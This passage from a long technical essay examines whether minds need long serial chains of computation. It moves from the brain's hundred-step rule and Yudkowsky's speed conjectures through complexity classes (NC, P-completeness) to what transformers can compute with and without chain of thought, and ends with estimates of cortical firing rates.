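With those allowances, the rule is good evidence that shallow methods exist for whatever people do in half a second. For those tasks, massive parallelism is enough, given the right connections. The rule is much weaker evidence about how an engineer should build a machine. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that electronic parts switch a million times faster than neurons, so designers of artificial systems might see no need to respect the brain's limits. They answered that chips were even shorter of units and connections than brains were, so nature's parallel solutions would be useful to engineers for the foreseeable future. But a shortage of units and connections is a reason to use fewer of them in parallel. Parts a million times faster than neurons can take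 100 million steps in the half-second that allows a brain 100, and the hundred-step rule gives a designer no reason to stop at 100.

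## The view that parallelism only makes up for slowness

Yudkowsky has argued for more than two decades that a designer with fast parts should use far more than 100 serial steps. In his view, the brain is so parallel largely because its parts are so slow, and a mind made of faster parts could replace much of that parallelism with longer chains of steps.

Yudkowsky first put this view cautiously, in a passage headed "Massive serialism" in his 2002 chapter. He observed that even the simplest human thought can go no faster than the neurons that carry it out. He allowed that an AI might have to use much of its speed to imitate parallel hardware, but its simple and routine deliberation might still run orders of magnitude faster than its more demanding thoughts. With enough hardware or good enough software, he added, even its full intelligence might run substantially faster than human deliberation.

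For example, 1,000 processors at 2 GHz, each updating one synapse per cycle, would need almost three hours to simulate one second of a brain in which every synapse is active at the 200 Hz limit. But if a thought takes a person one second and needs only a ten-millionth of those updates, the same machine could finish it in a millisecond. A brain can't speed up this way, because leaving most of it idle does not make the rest any faster.

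In 2002 Yudkowsky still thought the brain had far more total computing power than any supercomputer of the time, counting each synaptic signal as one floating-point operation. He also warned that the brain's built-in support for recognising patterns could take an enormous amount of computation to simulate.

By 2007 he had a reason to think a machine might not have to simulate all of it. In a blog post, *Cached Thoughts*, he asked readers to imagine writing programs for a hundred billion processors running at 100 Hz. A programmer would rely heavily on caching, storing the results of earlier operations and looking them up instead of recomputing them. He called it "a good guess" that most of human cognition consists of such lookups. A year later he extended this into the conjecture that a midsize computer cluster could out-think a person despite having less total computing power. He presented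 both ideas as suspicions and offered no measurements.

### The price of imitation

The conjecture relies on the fact that a fast processor can imitate many slow units by updating them in turn, while slow units cannot imitate its speed. But a machine that imitated a brain this way would need ten million 2 GHz cores (the independent processors on a chip) to keep up with every synapse, even if each core made one update per cycle.

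Elsewhere in his 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors. If that is what he meant by a midsize cluster, and each processor had four cores, the cluster would run a full imitation of the brain 2,500 times slower than the brain itself runs. To keep up with a person, the AI would have to skip 99.96 per cent of the imitation's updates. To think 100 times faster than a person, it could perform only one update in 250,000.

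The price depends heavily on what the machine has to imitate:

| What the machine updates | Updates per second | 2 GHz cores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, at the 200 Hz limit | 2 × 10^16 | 10 million |
| Every synapse, at an average of one signal a second | 10^14 | 50,000 |
| Every neuron, as one operation at 100 Hz | 10^13 | 5,000 |

The second row accounts for most neurons being quiet most of the time. On a common rough estimate, neurons average about one spike a second. Skipping silent synapses therefore cuts the computation by a factor of 200 and requires no understanding of how thinking works, but the 4,000-core cluster would still be about 12 times too slow. The third row uses the processor count from 2007. It brings the computing power needed close to that of a midsize cluster, but only by treating a neuron's response to a thousand inputs as a single operation.

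Actual simulations have taken much more computer time, because updating a synapse takes several instructions and the data have to come from memory. *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a forum post, cites a 2013 simulation in which one of the world's largest computers took 40 minutes to reproduce one second of brain activity, 2,400 times slower than real time. That simulation covered only about 1.7 billion neurons, a fiftieth of the number in a human brain. The post concludes that the first human-level AIs are unlikely to think fast unless there is a "shortcut" to intelligence. Yudkowsky conjectures that such a shortcut exists.

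### What a stored answer saves

Multiplication shows how a cache can save steps but grows quickly with the size of the problem. A machine that stored the products of all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers could multiply any pair in one step. The school method needs only the hundred products of single digits and some simple additions, but it takes a couple of dozen steps. For six-digit numbers, the full table grows to 810 billion entries, while the school method needs about a hundred steps.

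A slow machine has to use the big table to answer in time, while a fast one can use the small table and do the extra steps. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a brain that stores answers because it has no time to derive them. But although the fast machine in this example needs less memory, it performs more operations per question than the machine with the big table. Replacing lookups with derivations therefore can't by itself explain how a cluster would think with less total computing power.

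The saving in work has to come from the way a brain looks things up. In the earlier matching example, the machine compares an image with a million stored patterns at once. It performs about two billion operations and then discards the results of 999,999 comparisons. In *Geometric Learning Algorithms*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (1990) complained that in neural networks generally, much of the computation in a typical retrieval plays no part in determining the answer.

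His remedy was to organise the stored items so that the machine can ignore most of them. Suppose 20 yes-or-no questions about an image sort the million patterns into about a million pigeonholes. The machine answers the questions, goes to one pigeonhole and compares the image with the pattern there. That takes about 2,000 operations, a millionth of the number needed to compare the image with every pattern. In an earlier paper, *Efficient Algorithms with Neural Network Behavior*, Omohundro estimated that methods based on hierarchical data structures could make a memory of roughly human capacity a billion times faster.

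Real images are noisy, which makes the shortcut less reliable. If each of the 20 answers has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the machine goes to the wrong pigeonhole 64 per cent of the time. It can compensate by also checking every pigeonhole that differs in one or two answers. That makes 211 pigeonholes, and the right one is among them 92 per cent of the time. The search then takes about 420,000 operations, nearly 5,000 times fewer than two billion. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that someone can find 20 questions that divide the patterns evenly. For photographs of real objects, finding good questions may be most of the problem.

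This is the best support for the conjecture so far, but it does not show that slowness caused the waste. All 20 questions can be asked at once, so even a machine with slow parts has time for them. Omohundro also wrote that his ideas apply to both serial and parallel machines. The brain may already do something similar, since most of its neurons are silent at any moment.

A fast processor reduces the amount of hardware that has to be able to compute. A synapse both stores information and acts on it, so a brain that stores more needs more parts that compute. A computer can keep a stored pattern in cheap memory until the processor uses it. Some of the brain's parallel hardware may therefore be storage, in which case counting all of it as computing power would exaggerate how much a fast machine has to match.

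### The extra work of shallow methods

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) and *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Kaj Sotala, 2012) supported Yudkowsky's side with a more general argument. For many problems, the best parallel method takes more total work than the best serial one, so a brain that has to finish in 100 steps may be doing operations that a method with more serial steps would not need.

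Finding a route illustrates how large the difference can be. Suppose 1,000 towns are joined by 2,000 roads and strung out along a valley, so that the two ends are 500 roads apart. The task is to find the smallest number of roads between them.

A serial machine starts at one end and works outwards, checking each road at most once from each side. This takes at most 4,000 checks, or two microseconds at one check per cycle. Slow parallel hardware can run the same method with every town updating its label at once, as in Hillis's path-finding example. But the labels still have to spread along 500 roads, which takes two and a half seconds at 200 Hz.

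A different method fits into half a second. The machine keeps a table of the shortest known distance between every pair of towns. In each round, it tries every town as an intermediate stop for every pair and keeps the shortest distance. The maximum number of roads in a route doubles each round, so nine rounds are enough for a route of 500 roads. Each round needs one step to add distances and ten to find the smallest of a thousand sums. The total of 99 steps is just within the limit of 100, but the machine performs about 18 billion operations, over four million times as many as the serial method.

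This is an extreme case. The doubling method works out the distance between every pair of towns, although the question was about only one pair, and there are parallel methods that need less computation, especially when a nearly shortest route is good enough. For some other jobs, working in parallel adds no computation at all. For example, adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions whether the machine adds them one by one or in pairs.

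Still, a fast processor can carry out the operations of any parallel method one after another. Apart from bookkeeping and fetching data, then, the best serial method never needs more operations than the best parallel one, and it may need far fewer. How many operations a designer could save on a whole mind depends on how much of thinking resembles finding a route rather than adding up a list.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that many of the most important algorithms in computer science are hard to run in parallel. He suggested that people could do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently if their brains combined pattern matching with fast sequential processing. This is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's in 2008, because Bostrom would keep the brain's parallel hardware and add fast serial processing, whereas Yudkowsky suspected that a designer could do without most of the parallel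 hardware.

### Chess, arithmetic and serial depth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the idea "serial causal depth" and treated it as a resource in its own right: time for events that depend on earlier events. He calculated that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10^12 remarks long. A 2013 processor could run through a hundred times as many steps in a day.

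He also offered evidence that brains use their computing power badly. He put that power at roughly 10^16 operations a second, yet most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. At that rate, the brain of someone who does it in 30 seconds could perform 3 × 10^17 operations in that time, but the calculation takes only a couple of dozen steps.

Chess is a more interesting case because the best players are very good at it. Garry Kasparov matched the computer Deep Blue for long stretches while considering perhaps two moves a second. Yudkowsky gave Deep Blue's speed as two billion moves a second, though IBM's figure was 200 million positions. He inferred that Kasparov had made heavy use of his brain's parallel pattern recognition, and found his efficiency amazing for a mind with so little serial depth. But he added that a later program, Deep Rybka 3, played far better than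 Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations a second. By these figures, the program used less than a three-millionth of the brain's computing power.

Chess programs therefore do for one demanding task what the conjecture proposes for thinking in general. But brains did not evolve to play chess or multiply, and Yudkowsky himself gave this as the reason for Kasparov's inefficiency. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how much of that inefficiency comes from slow neurons and how much from using a brain for a task it did not evolve to do. Seeing or understanding speech would be a fairer test, since brains have been evolving to do those for much longer, but Yudkowsky had no comparable example for either.

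He had also become less interested in faster hardware. As a teenager he used to ask what would happen when ever-faster computers did the research on faster computers. By 2013 he no longer thought faster hardware was likely to be a key continuing factor in an AI's self-improvement, partly because serial speeds had risen little since 2004. He expected more from better algorithms, and thought the first AIs designed by people would probably take far more serial steps than they needed. Neither point changes how much faster existing processors already are than neurons.

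### A 10,000-fold speed advantage

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to that lead in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers about the dangers of advanced AI. They compared transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with fast neurons, which spike about a hundred times a second. They wrote that even if the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations, a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. The figure follows from dividing a billion by a hundred, then by 1,000.

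Critics replied that a spike stands for far more than 1,000 operations. They are right if the 1,000 counts total work, but not necessarily if it counts depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. In the simplest model, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has around 20,000 transistors, so 1,000 is much too low as a count of every transistor that has to switch.

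The allowance of 1,000 clock cycles is generous as a count of sequential steps. A machine with enough circuits can do the 1,000 multiplications at once and add the results in ten rounds, so it needs only 11 arithmetic operations in sequence, or 88 cycles at eight cycles each. Real neurons are more complicated than this, but simulating them would have to take more than ten times as many sequential steps to exceed the allowance. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much faster a machine could go if it had as much parallel hardware as it needed and signals between its parts took no time.

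*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls it "a sloppy argument" to conclude from clock speeds alone that AIs think faster than people. It uses throughput instead. At 10^15 operations a second per person, the world's population totals about 8 × 10^24 operations a second. An AI population that exceeded this total would be faster than humanity in an important sense, whatever its clock rate.

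At its peak, an H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so 20 of them could supply one operation for each of the brain's 2 × 10^16 synaptic updates a second. Running this imitation of the brain at the claimed 10,000-fold speedup would take about 200,000 chips. They would also have to exchange results every half microsecond, and delays in memory and wiring may make that impossible.

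Yudkowsky and Soares were asking how fast a machine could think, and a high price does not make a speed impossible to reach. But an owner with 200,000 chips could instead run 10,000 imitations at human speed, which would get as much done on work that divides into separate jobs. The single fast mind is better when each idea depends on the one before. It also becomes cheaper if the machine can skip most of the brain's updates, so the practical importance of the 10,000-fold figure depends on the 2008 conjecture.

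### What evolution could not try

The most direct objection to that conjecture is that the brain's parallel work is real computation, more like what a graphics chip does than like looking up stored answers. With every glance, the brain receives an image it has never received before and has to process it point by point.

Some of that work is certainly unavoidable, since a machine that sees has to read its input. Even if all two million fibres from a person's eyes each carried 200 signals a second, that would be 400 million signals, which a single 2 GHz core could read in a fifth of its time. The brain's upper figure of 2 × 10^16 synaptic updates a second is 50 million times that number. Nobody has shown how much of the difference a good method could avoid. The brain does perform those updates, but that doesn't show they are all needed, because the doubling method in the valley also performs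 18 billion operations that aren't all needed.

Hundreds of millions of years of evolution don't show that the brain's methods are the most economical, because only methods that slow neurons can run in time could evolve. Suppose there were a way of recognising objects that used a thousandth of the operations but took 10,000 steps in a row. An animal using it would need 50 seconds to notice a predator, so the method would not have evolved. Brains would lack such a method whether or not one exists, so its absence isn't evidence either way.

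AI researchers are not limited to slow neurons, so their failure to find a method that takes many serial steps but little total computation would be better evidence that none exists. However, their search has been uneven, because they took the idea of neural networks from the brain and have since developed it on massively parallel chips. Their success shows that highly parallel methods work on fast hardware, which counts somewhat against the idea that a designer would abandon these methods once she had fast processors. It is weaker evidence about methods that few people have tried.

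The answer probably differs from one mental ability to another. Vision mostly involves processing many parts of an image at once, and thousands of steps in a row would plausibly add little. Fast serial computation looks more useful for planning and reasoning, since people already hand long calculations to a computer and then think about the result. A designer could build the same arrangement into a single mind by adding a small, fast serial processor to a highly parallel, brain-like machine. This would help even if long chains of steps were better for only some parts of thinking, so the designer would not have to bet, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, that most of the brain's work is avoidable.

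## The view that some problems need long chains of steps

Both views so far assume that a designer can choose between doing steps at once and doing them in turn, but for some problems the steps may have to be done in turn. The mathematician John von Neumann raised this possibility in *The Computer and the Brain*, which he wrote as lectures for Yale University. He was due to give them in the spring of 1956 but fell ill. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, the unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, after his death.

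Von Neumann compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day. He reckoned the artificial parts were 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, but that neurons were 100 million to a billion times better on size and energy use. He divided one advantage by the other and found that a brain could perform about 10,000 times as many actions in the same time as a machine of the same size. He expected an efficient brain to do many things at once and an efficient computer to do them one after another.

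He then warned that the division is valid only if serial and parallel operation can replace each other freely, and wrote that they are "not unrestrictedly substitutable for each other". Doing a serial job in parallel may require a completely different method, which may not exist. Doing a parallel job serially is easier but takes more memory, because the machine must store early results until it finishes the rest.

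### Problems that speed up and problems that seem not to

Von Neumann did not explain how to tell which jobs are hard to split into steps that can run in parallel. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, have since partly answered that question.

A problem belongs to the class P if a machine taking one step at a time can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2^n is about 10^30. Theorists therefore treat P as a rough definition of the problems that computers can solve in practice.

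*Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) introduces the theory of parallel computation with a story about an employee who has to speed up the design of an imaginary product, the bandersnatch. Her company has a good serial method, but it takes a month. She buys a machine with as many processors as she likes, each able to read any part of a shared memory in one step. She practises on the problem of sorting.

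To sort 1,000 numbers, she assigns a processor to every pair, a million in all. In one step, each processor checks which number in its pair is larger. The machine then counts how many others each number is larger than by adding up the results in pairs, which takes ten steps. This count gives the number's place in the sorted list, and in one last step every number moves there. That makes 12 steps, while a good serial method needs about 10,000 comparisons. Sorting a million numbers this way takes ten more steps but needs a trillion processors.

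Sorting therefore belongs to NC, the class of problems that a machine can solve in very few parallel steps with a reasonable number of processors. The number of steps can be at most some fixed power of the logarithm of n, and the number of processors at most some fixed power of n. The course page *Computer Science 456/656* explains that the letters stand for "Nick's Class", after Nicholas Pippenger. Finding the shortest route through a network is also in NC, because the doubling method described earlier meets both limits.

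The employee then turns to bandersnatch design and makes no progress. A colleague suggests that she show the problem to be P-complete. A problem in P is P-complete if a highly parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would give a fast parallel method for everything in P, so P and NC would be the same class.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates given its inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. For example, a small circuit could have inputs a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, with the value of gate 5 as its output.

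| Gate | Operation | Value | Earliest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a AND b | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | NOT c | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | gate 1 OR c | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | gate 3 AND a | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | gate 4 OR gate 2 | 1 | 4 |

The total work is five operations and the depth is four, because gates 1 and 2 don't depend on each other. A designer could shorten the chain by guessing. While one worker finds the value of gate 3, a second works out the rest of the circuit assuming the value is 0, and a third does the same assuming it is 1. Once the value is known, the designer keeps the right answer and throws the other away.

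Guessing works very well if each stage passes only one value to the next. The designer can write each stage as a table with two entries, the output for 0 and the output for 1, and combine neighbouring tables in pairs. A chain of a million stages then takes about 20 rounds. But if each stage passes on 100 values, the table needs 2^100 entries, about 10^30, and no machine could hold it. A problem is therefore serial only if it has a long chain of dependent steps and each step passes on too much information for anyone to try all the possibilities.

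Nobody has proved that P-complete problems lack a fast parallel method. Whether P equals NC is an open question, though most theorists believe that the two differ. According to Greenlaw and colleagues, algorithm designers have failed to find a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem. The course notes *Parallel complexity theory* explain that this is better evidence than failure on a single problem, which might be bad luck. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give one for all the others, so every failed attempt on any of them counts. The programmer who could not imagine a mind made of 200 Hz parts had not searched in this way.

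### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) brought this theory to machine learning in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They complained that researchers usually give a model's computation as a single number, as if wide and deep computations were interchangeable. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and predicting how physical systems change, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation.

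They illustrate this with Sudoku. Extra processors help with a batch of easy puzzles, whose blanks a solver can fill in independently, but not with one hard puzzle in which each blank depends on others.

They formally define a problem as parallel if it belongs to a class called TC, which contains the same problems as NC, and as inherently serial if it does not. They assume that TC is smaller than P, and acknowledge that their distinction would fail if someone proved otherwise.

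The definition concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, so a "parallel" problem can still need many steps. A method whose number of steps is the cube of the base-2 logarithm of the input size takes about 8,000 steps on a million items, or 40 seconds at 200 Hz. On 1,000 items, it takes about 1,000 steps and may be no faster than going through the items one by one. Both counts far exceed the 100 successive steps a brain could complete in half a second at that rate.

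Liu and colleagues propose four kinds of problem as inherently serial.

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each on or off, with a rule for producing the next row. Under Rule 110, a cell is on in the next row if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless it and both its neighbours are on. With a suitable starting row, this rule can run any computer program. A general shortcut for predicting a distant row would be a shortcut for every program, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a machine has to work through the rows in order.

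A simple rule doesn't always have this effect. Under Rule 90, a cell is on in the next row if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Its state 1,048,576 rows later can be found just as easily, because it will be on if exactly one of the two cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right is on in the starting row. Watching a few rows wouldn't reveal that Rule 90 allows this shortcut and the other rule probably doesn't.

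The task in **many-body mechanics** is to predict, to limited precision, where a set of moving particles will be at a later time. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off each other and walls can act as logic gates, with a ball's presence standing for 1 and its absence for 0. Someone who could always predict where the balls end up without working through the collisions could therefore also find a circuit's output without working through its gates.

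Liu and colleagues extend this to predicting video. If a model keeps track of every object's position and speed, the next frame is easy to predict. If it loses track of a ball that rolls behind a wall, it has to simulate all the collisions since the ball disappeared.

**Sequential decisions.** The evidence here is a theorem about an artificial game. The player sees a circuit of AND and OR gates, the circuit's inputs, and a separate chain of gates that all output 1. She commits to either the circuit or the chain and picks gates from it. If all the gates she picked output 1, her score is the depth of the deepest one. If the chain is 30 gates long, she should choose the circuit only if it has a gate more than 30 levels deep that outputs 1.

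Finding how deep the 1s go in the circuit is P-complete, and so is estimating that depth to within any fixed factor. If a player had a fast parallel rule that always earned at least a tenth of the best possible score, an experimenter could use it to make such an estimate by offering her chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The length at which she stopped preferring the circuit would give the approximate depth. So if TC is smaller than P, no such rule exists.

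The theorem rules out even rough answers, which makes it stronger than the other three arguments. But Liu and colleagues built the game around a hard circuit, and driving a car or running a shop may not contain one. They also list ways around the result. A system could spend many serial steps learning a good policy and then compress it into a fast one, or its owner could accept very bad decisions in rare cases.

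They argue separately that learning a policy takes serial steps, because a learner has to play through the consequences of a decision in order. Running a thousand trials in parallel gives a less noisy estimate of the reward but doesn't shorten any of the trials.

**Mathematical question answering.** A school word problem has a structure like a circuit's. If Ann has twice as many apples as Bob, and Bob has three more than Carol, a solver needs Carol's number to get Bob's and Bob's to get Ann's. Evaluating arithmetic circuits in general is P-complete. Any such circuit can be written as a word problem, so word problems of unlimited length are as hard as circuits. But real school problems have only a handful of steps, and the argument does not establish that they are hard to solve in parallel. Liu and colleagues say only that mathematical question answering is likely to be serial.

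They add that their claims concern the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate parallel answer may be good enough.

They also prove a theorem about diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many rounds, one after another. Each round refines the same answer, and under certain conditions a fixed number of rounds gets close enough to identify the right one. Further rounds then take more time but don't let the model solve more serial problems. The proof assumes a well-trained model of fixed depth and a set of possible outputs that does not become more complex as the problem grows.

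### What one pass through a transformer can compute

The hypothesis matters for AI because nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network designed to process a whole text at once. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, it processes all token positions at the same time. At each position, it gathers information from other positions through a process called attention, then does a small separate calculation.

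A model has the same number of layers however long the text is. Liu and colleagues point out that a model with 96 layers processes a text of 32,768 tokens in 96 layer-steps during training. Each layer performs a fixed number of operations in a row. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, therefore has bounded depth.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about such networks. The central result is that a single forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. The circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, with any number of inputs per gate. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

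The proof replaces the transformer piece by piece with gates. Attention takes weighted averages over all the tokens, and majority gates can do this in a fixed number of steps. Each transformer layer becomes a few layers of gates, so a fixed number of transformer layers becomes a fixed number of gate layers. The proof assumes that the model stores numbers with limited precision, with the number of digits growing only as the logarithm of the text's length. If the number of digits is fixed, the model falls into AC0, a weaker class whose circuits have no majority gates and provably cannot take a majority vote.

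A majority gate is much like a simple neuron that fires when its inputs pass a threshold. Quick recognition also has a fixed depth, as a TC0 circuit does, taking about 100 steps however much there is to see. TC0 is therefore a reasonable first model of what a brain does at a glance. Its circuits can do nontrivial computations, such as sorting lists and multiplying large numbers.

One problem that seems to need more sequential steps as it grows is working out where five cups in a row end up after a list of instructions for rearranging them. Two successive rearrangements always amount to a single one, so a parallel machine can combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one rearrangement remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so the depth is not fixed. Theorists conjecture that no fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size can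 handle lists of every length. If they are right, a single forward pass of a given transformer cannot track the cups once the list is long enough.

The cup problem is in NC, so it is not inherently serial by the definition of Liu and colleagues. If the conjecture is true, a forward pass fails even on some problems that are easy for a parallel machine whose depth grows slightly with the input. The conjecture is unproven, though *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes it as widely believed. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P is an open question.

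### What a chain of thought adds

Language models can get round the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass on the result. Each new token can depend on all the earlier ones, so every pass adds to the depth of the computation. A model with 96 layers that writes 32,768 tokens runs 3,145,728 layer-steps in a row.

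In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. For the five-gate circuit above, the model writes the value of each gate in order, producing 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. To find each value, it only has to look back at one or two earlier ones and apply a single operation, which takes little depth.

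The number of tokens makes a large difference. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), showed that a chain adds little if its length grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. A chain as long as the input lets the model recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with fixed memory can check by reading left to right. Tracking the cups is one such task. The table gives the main results as Kolaitis and Sengupta report them, for slightly different idealisations of the transformer.

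| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that takes a serial machine more than about n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A short chain adds so little because a parallel machine can try every possible chain. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes ten yes-or-no tokens, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A wide enough circuit can check them all at once, testing whether each token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it, and only the true chain passes. With 1,000 yes-or-no tokens, there are 2^1000 possible chains, far too many to check this way.

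For longer chains, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps enlarges the set of problems a transformer can solve.

All of these results are about what a network could compute with the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal warned that a transformer able to express a method won't necessarily learn it from examples. The negative results still apply to trained models, since training can't produce an ability that no setting of the weights provides.

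### Networks whose depth grows with the input

Besides writing tokens, a transformer can gain depth by having more layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied transformers whose number of layers grows as the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that these transformers can recognise regular languages and decide whether a path connects two points in a network of links. Under standard conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth can do neither in a single pass.

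Logarithmic growth is slow. If a task needs four more layers each time the input doubles, a model that can handle 1,000 tokens needs only 40 more layers to handle a million. Merrill and Sabharwal found that adding layers solves these problems more efficiently than adding width or writing more tokens. When they trained models to recognise regular languages, the depth the models needed closely matched the theory.

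Checking whether two points in a network are connected probably takes a number of sequential steps that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the network's size. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) links transformers to a standard model of large computer clusters, in which machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. In that model, every known method for solving the problem on sparse networks needs a number of rounds that grows at least this fast, and theorists now base other proofs on the conjecture that no faster method exists.

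A model can also run the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. When the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the looped transformer can do strictly more. A written token carries only a few bits from one pass to the next, while a loop passes on the full internal state at every position. That state is too large to guess, so the guessing argument that shows short chains of thought add no power does not apply to short loops.

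Extra tokens can help a model without adding depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) concerns blank tokens that give the network more positions to calculate in. These tokens widen the computation, so a model that improves with them has not necessarily gained from longer chains of steps.

### From hard problems to intelligence

If the conjectures are true, some problems in P need depth that no amount of parallel hardware can replace. Showing that an intelligent system has to solve such problems requires a further argument.

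The theory describes how difficulty grows with problem size but sets no limit at any particular size. A fixed-depth network that must eventually fail as lists of cup moves get longer might still handle every list anyone gives it. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites work in which leading language models were almost perfect at the connection problem on small networks, but the problem became harder for transformers to learn as the networks grew. An engineer therefore can't use P-completeness to calculate how many serial steps a mind needs.

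Worst cases may also be rare. Suppose each gate in a chain of a million AND and OR gates combines the previous gate's output with a new input set by a coin toss. An AND gate whose new input is 0 always outputs 0, and an OR gate whose new input is 1 always outputs 1. About half the gates therefore have outputs that don't depend on earlier gates, and the final output can be computed by starting from the last of these. It is among the final 20 gates in all but about one in a million such chains. This chain would be easy to shorten anyway, because it carries one value at a time, but wider circuits can also have gates whose outputs don't depend on most of the earlier steps.

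Long exact predictions about the physical world are often useless, even to someone who can calculate them. Suppose an observer measures the position of a billiard ball to within a micrometre, and each collision multiplies the error by ten. After six collisions the error is a metre, and simulating a thousand more would not help her locate the ball. She does better to predict one or two collisions and then look again. An animal can likewise replace many of the steps in a long simulation with fresh observations.

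Human abilities also suggest that general intelligence does not require solving large serial problems unaided. Nobody can follow a million gates or a thousand rows of Rule 110 in their head. Von Neumann thought that the brain uses less "logical depth" than ordinary mathematics. He gave the example of the retina, which reorganises an image in only three successive synapses. He also pointed out that errors build up over a long calculation, which is a problem for noisy neural signals. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 1,000 steps comes out right 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of 10,000 steps almost never does.

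Early neural network researchers welcomed this. Language Log's *Brain Wars* reproduces a passage defending the perceptron, an early learning machine. The passage cites von Neumann's remark and suggests that the brain reaches many results "intuitively" where a program might need millions of logical steps. That is plausible for recognising a face, but it doesn't cover problems that people spend an hour working out on paper. Paper lets them store each intermediate result exactly and check it, so they can follow a much longer chain of reasoning than they could in their heads.

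The case for needing long chains of steps is much stronger in mathematics, programming and other fields where the starting point is exact and one wrong step can ruin the result. Greenlaw and colleagues suggest that the bandersnatch designer ask her boss to relax the problem, but someone who needs a valid proof can't accept a nearly valid one. A mathematician may find a short argument that replaces a long calculation. Otherwise, people hand the calculation to a computer. A mind can therefore be generally intelligent without doing very long chains of steps itself, but if it relies on a computer for them, it still depends on fast serial hardware.

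## How many steps in a row the brain takes

A chain of steps in the brain runs through many neurons, so the number of steps depends less on the 200 Hz limit for any one neuron than on how quickly one neuron can set off the next. It also depends on whether a neuron's response counts as one step or several.

### Average and peak firing rates

Most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) worked out the average firing rate in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, from its energy supply. He started from measurements of how fast the cortex burns glucose, subtracted the energy its cells use for everything except spikes, and divided the rest by the energy needed for one spike. This gave an average of 0.16 spikes a second, or about one spike per neuron every six seconds. When he changed several assumptions at once,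 all in ways that lowered the estimated energy per spike, the average rose only to 0.94 spikes a second.

Lennie estimated the energy a spike uses by taking a budget for rodent brains, Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), and scaling it up for the larger human neurons. According to the BioNumbers entry *Distribution of signaling-related ATP usage among different cellular mechanisms*, the rodent budget breaks down energy use at a mean rate of four spikes a second, 25 times Lennie's human average. The rates differ partly because, by his figures, a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human as in a rat.

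The database entry also cites a later revision, which accounts for spikes in mammals using less energy than those in the squid nerve fibre. This would raise Lennie's average, but not by much. Sending the spike through the cell makes up only about two-fifths of the energy in his estimate, so even if that part took no energy, the average would stay below 0.3.

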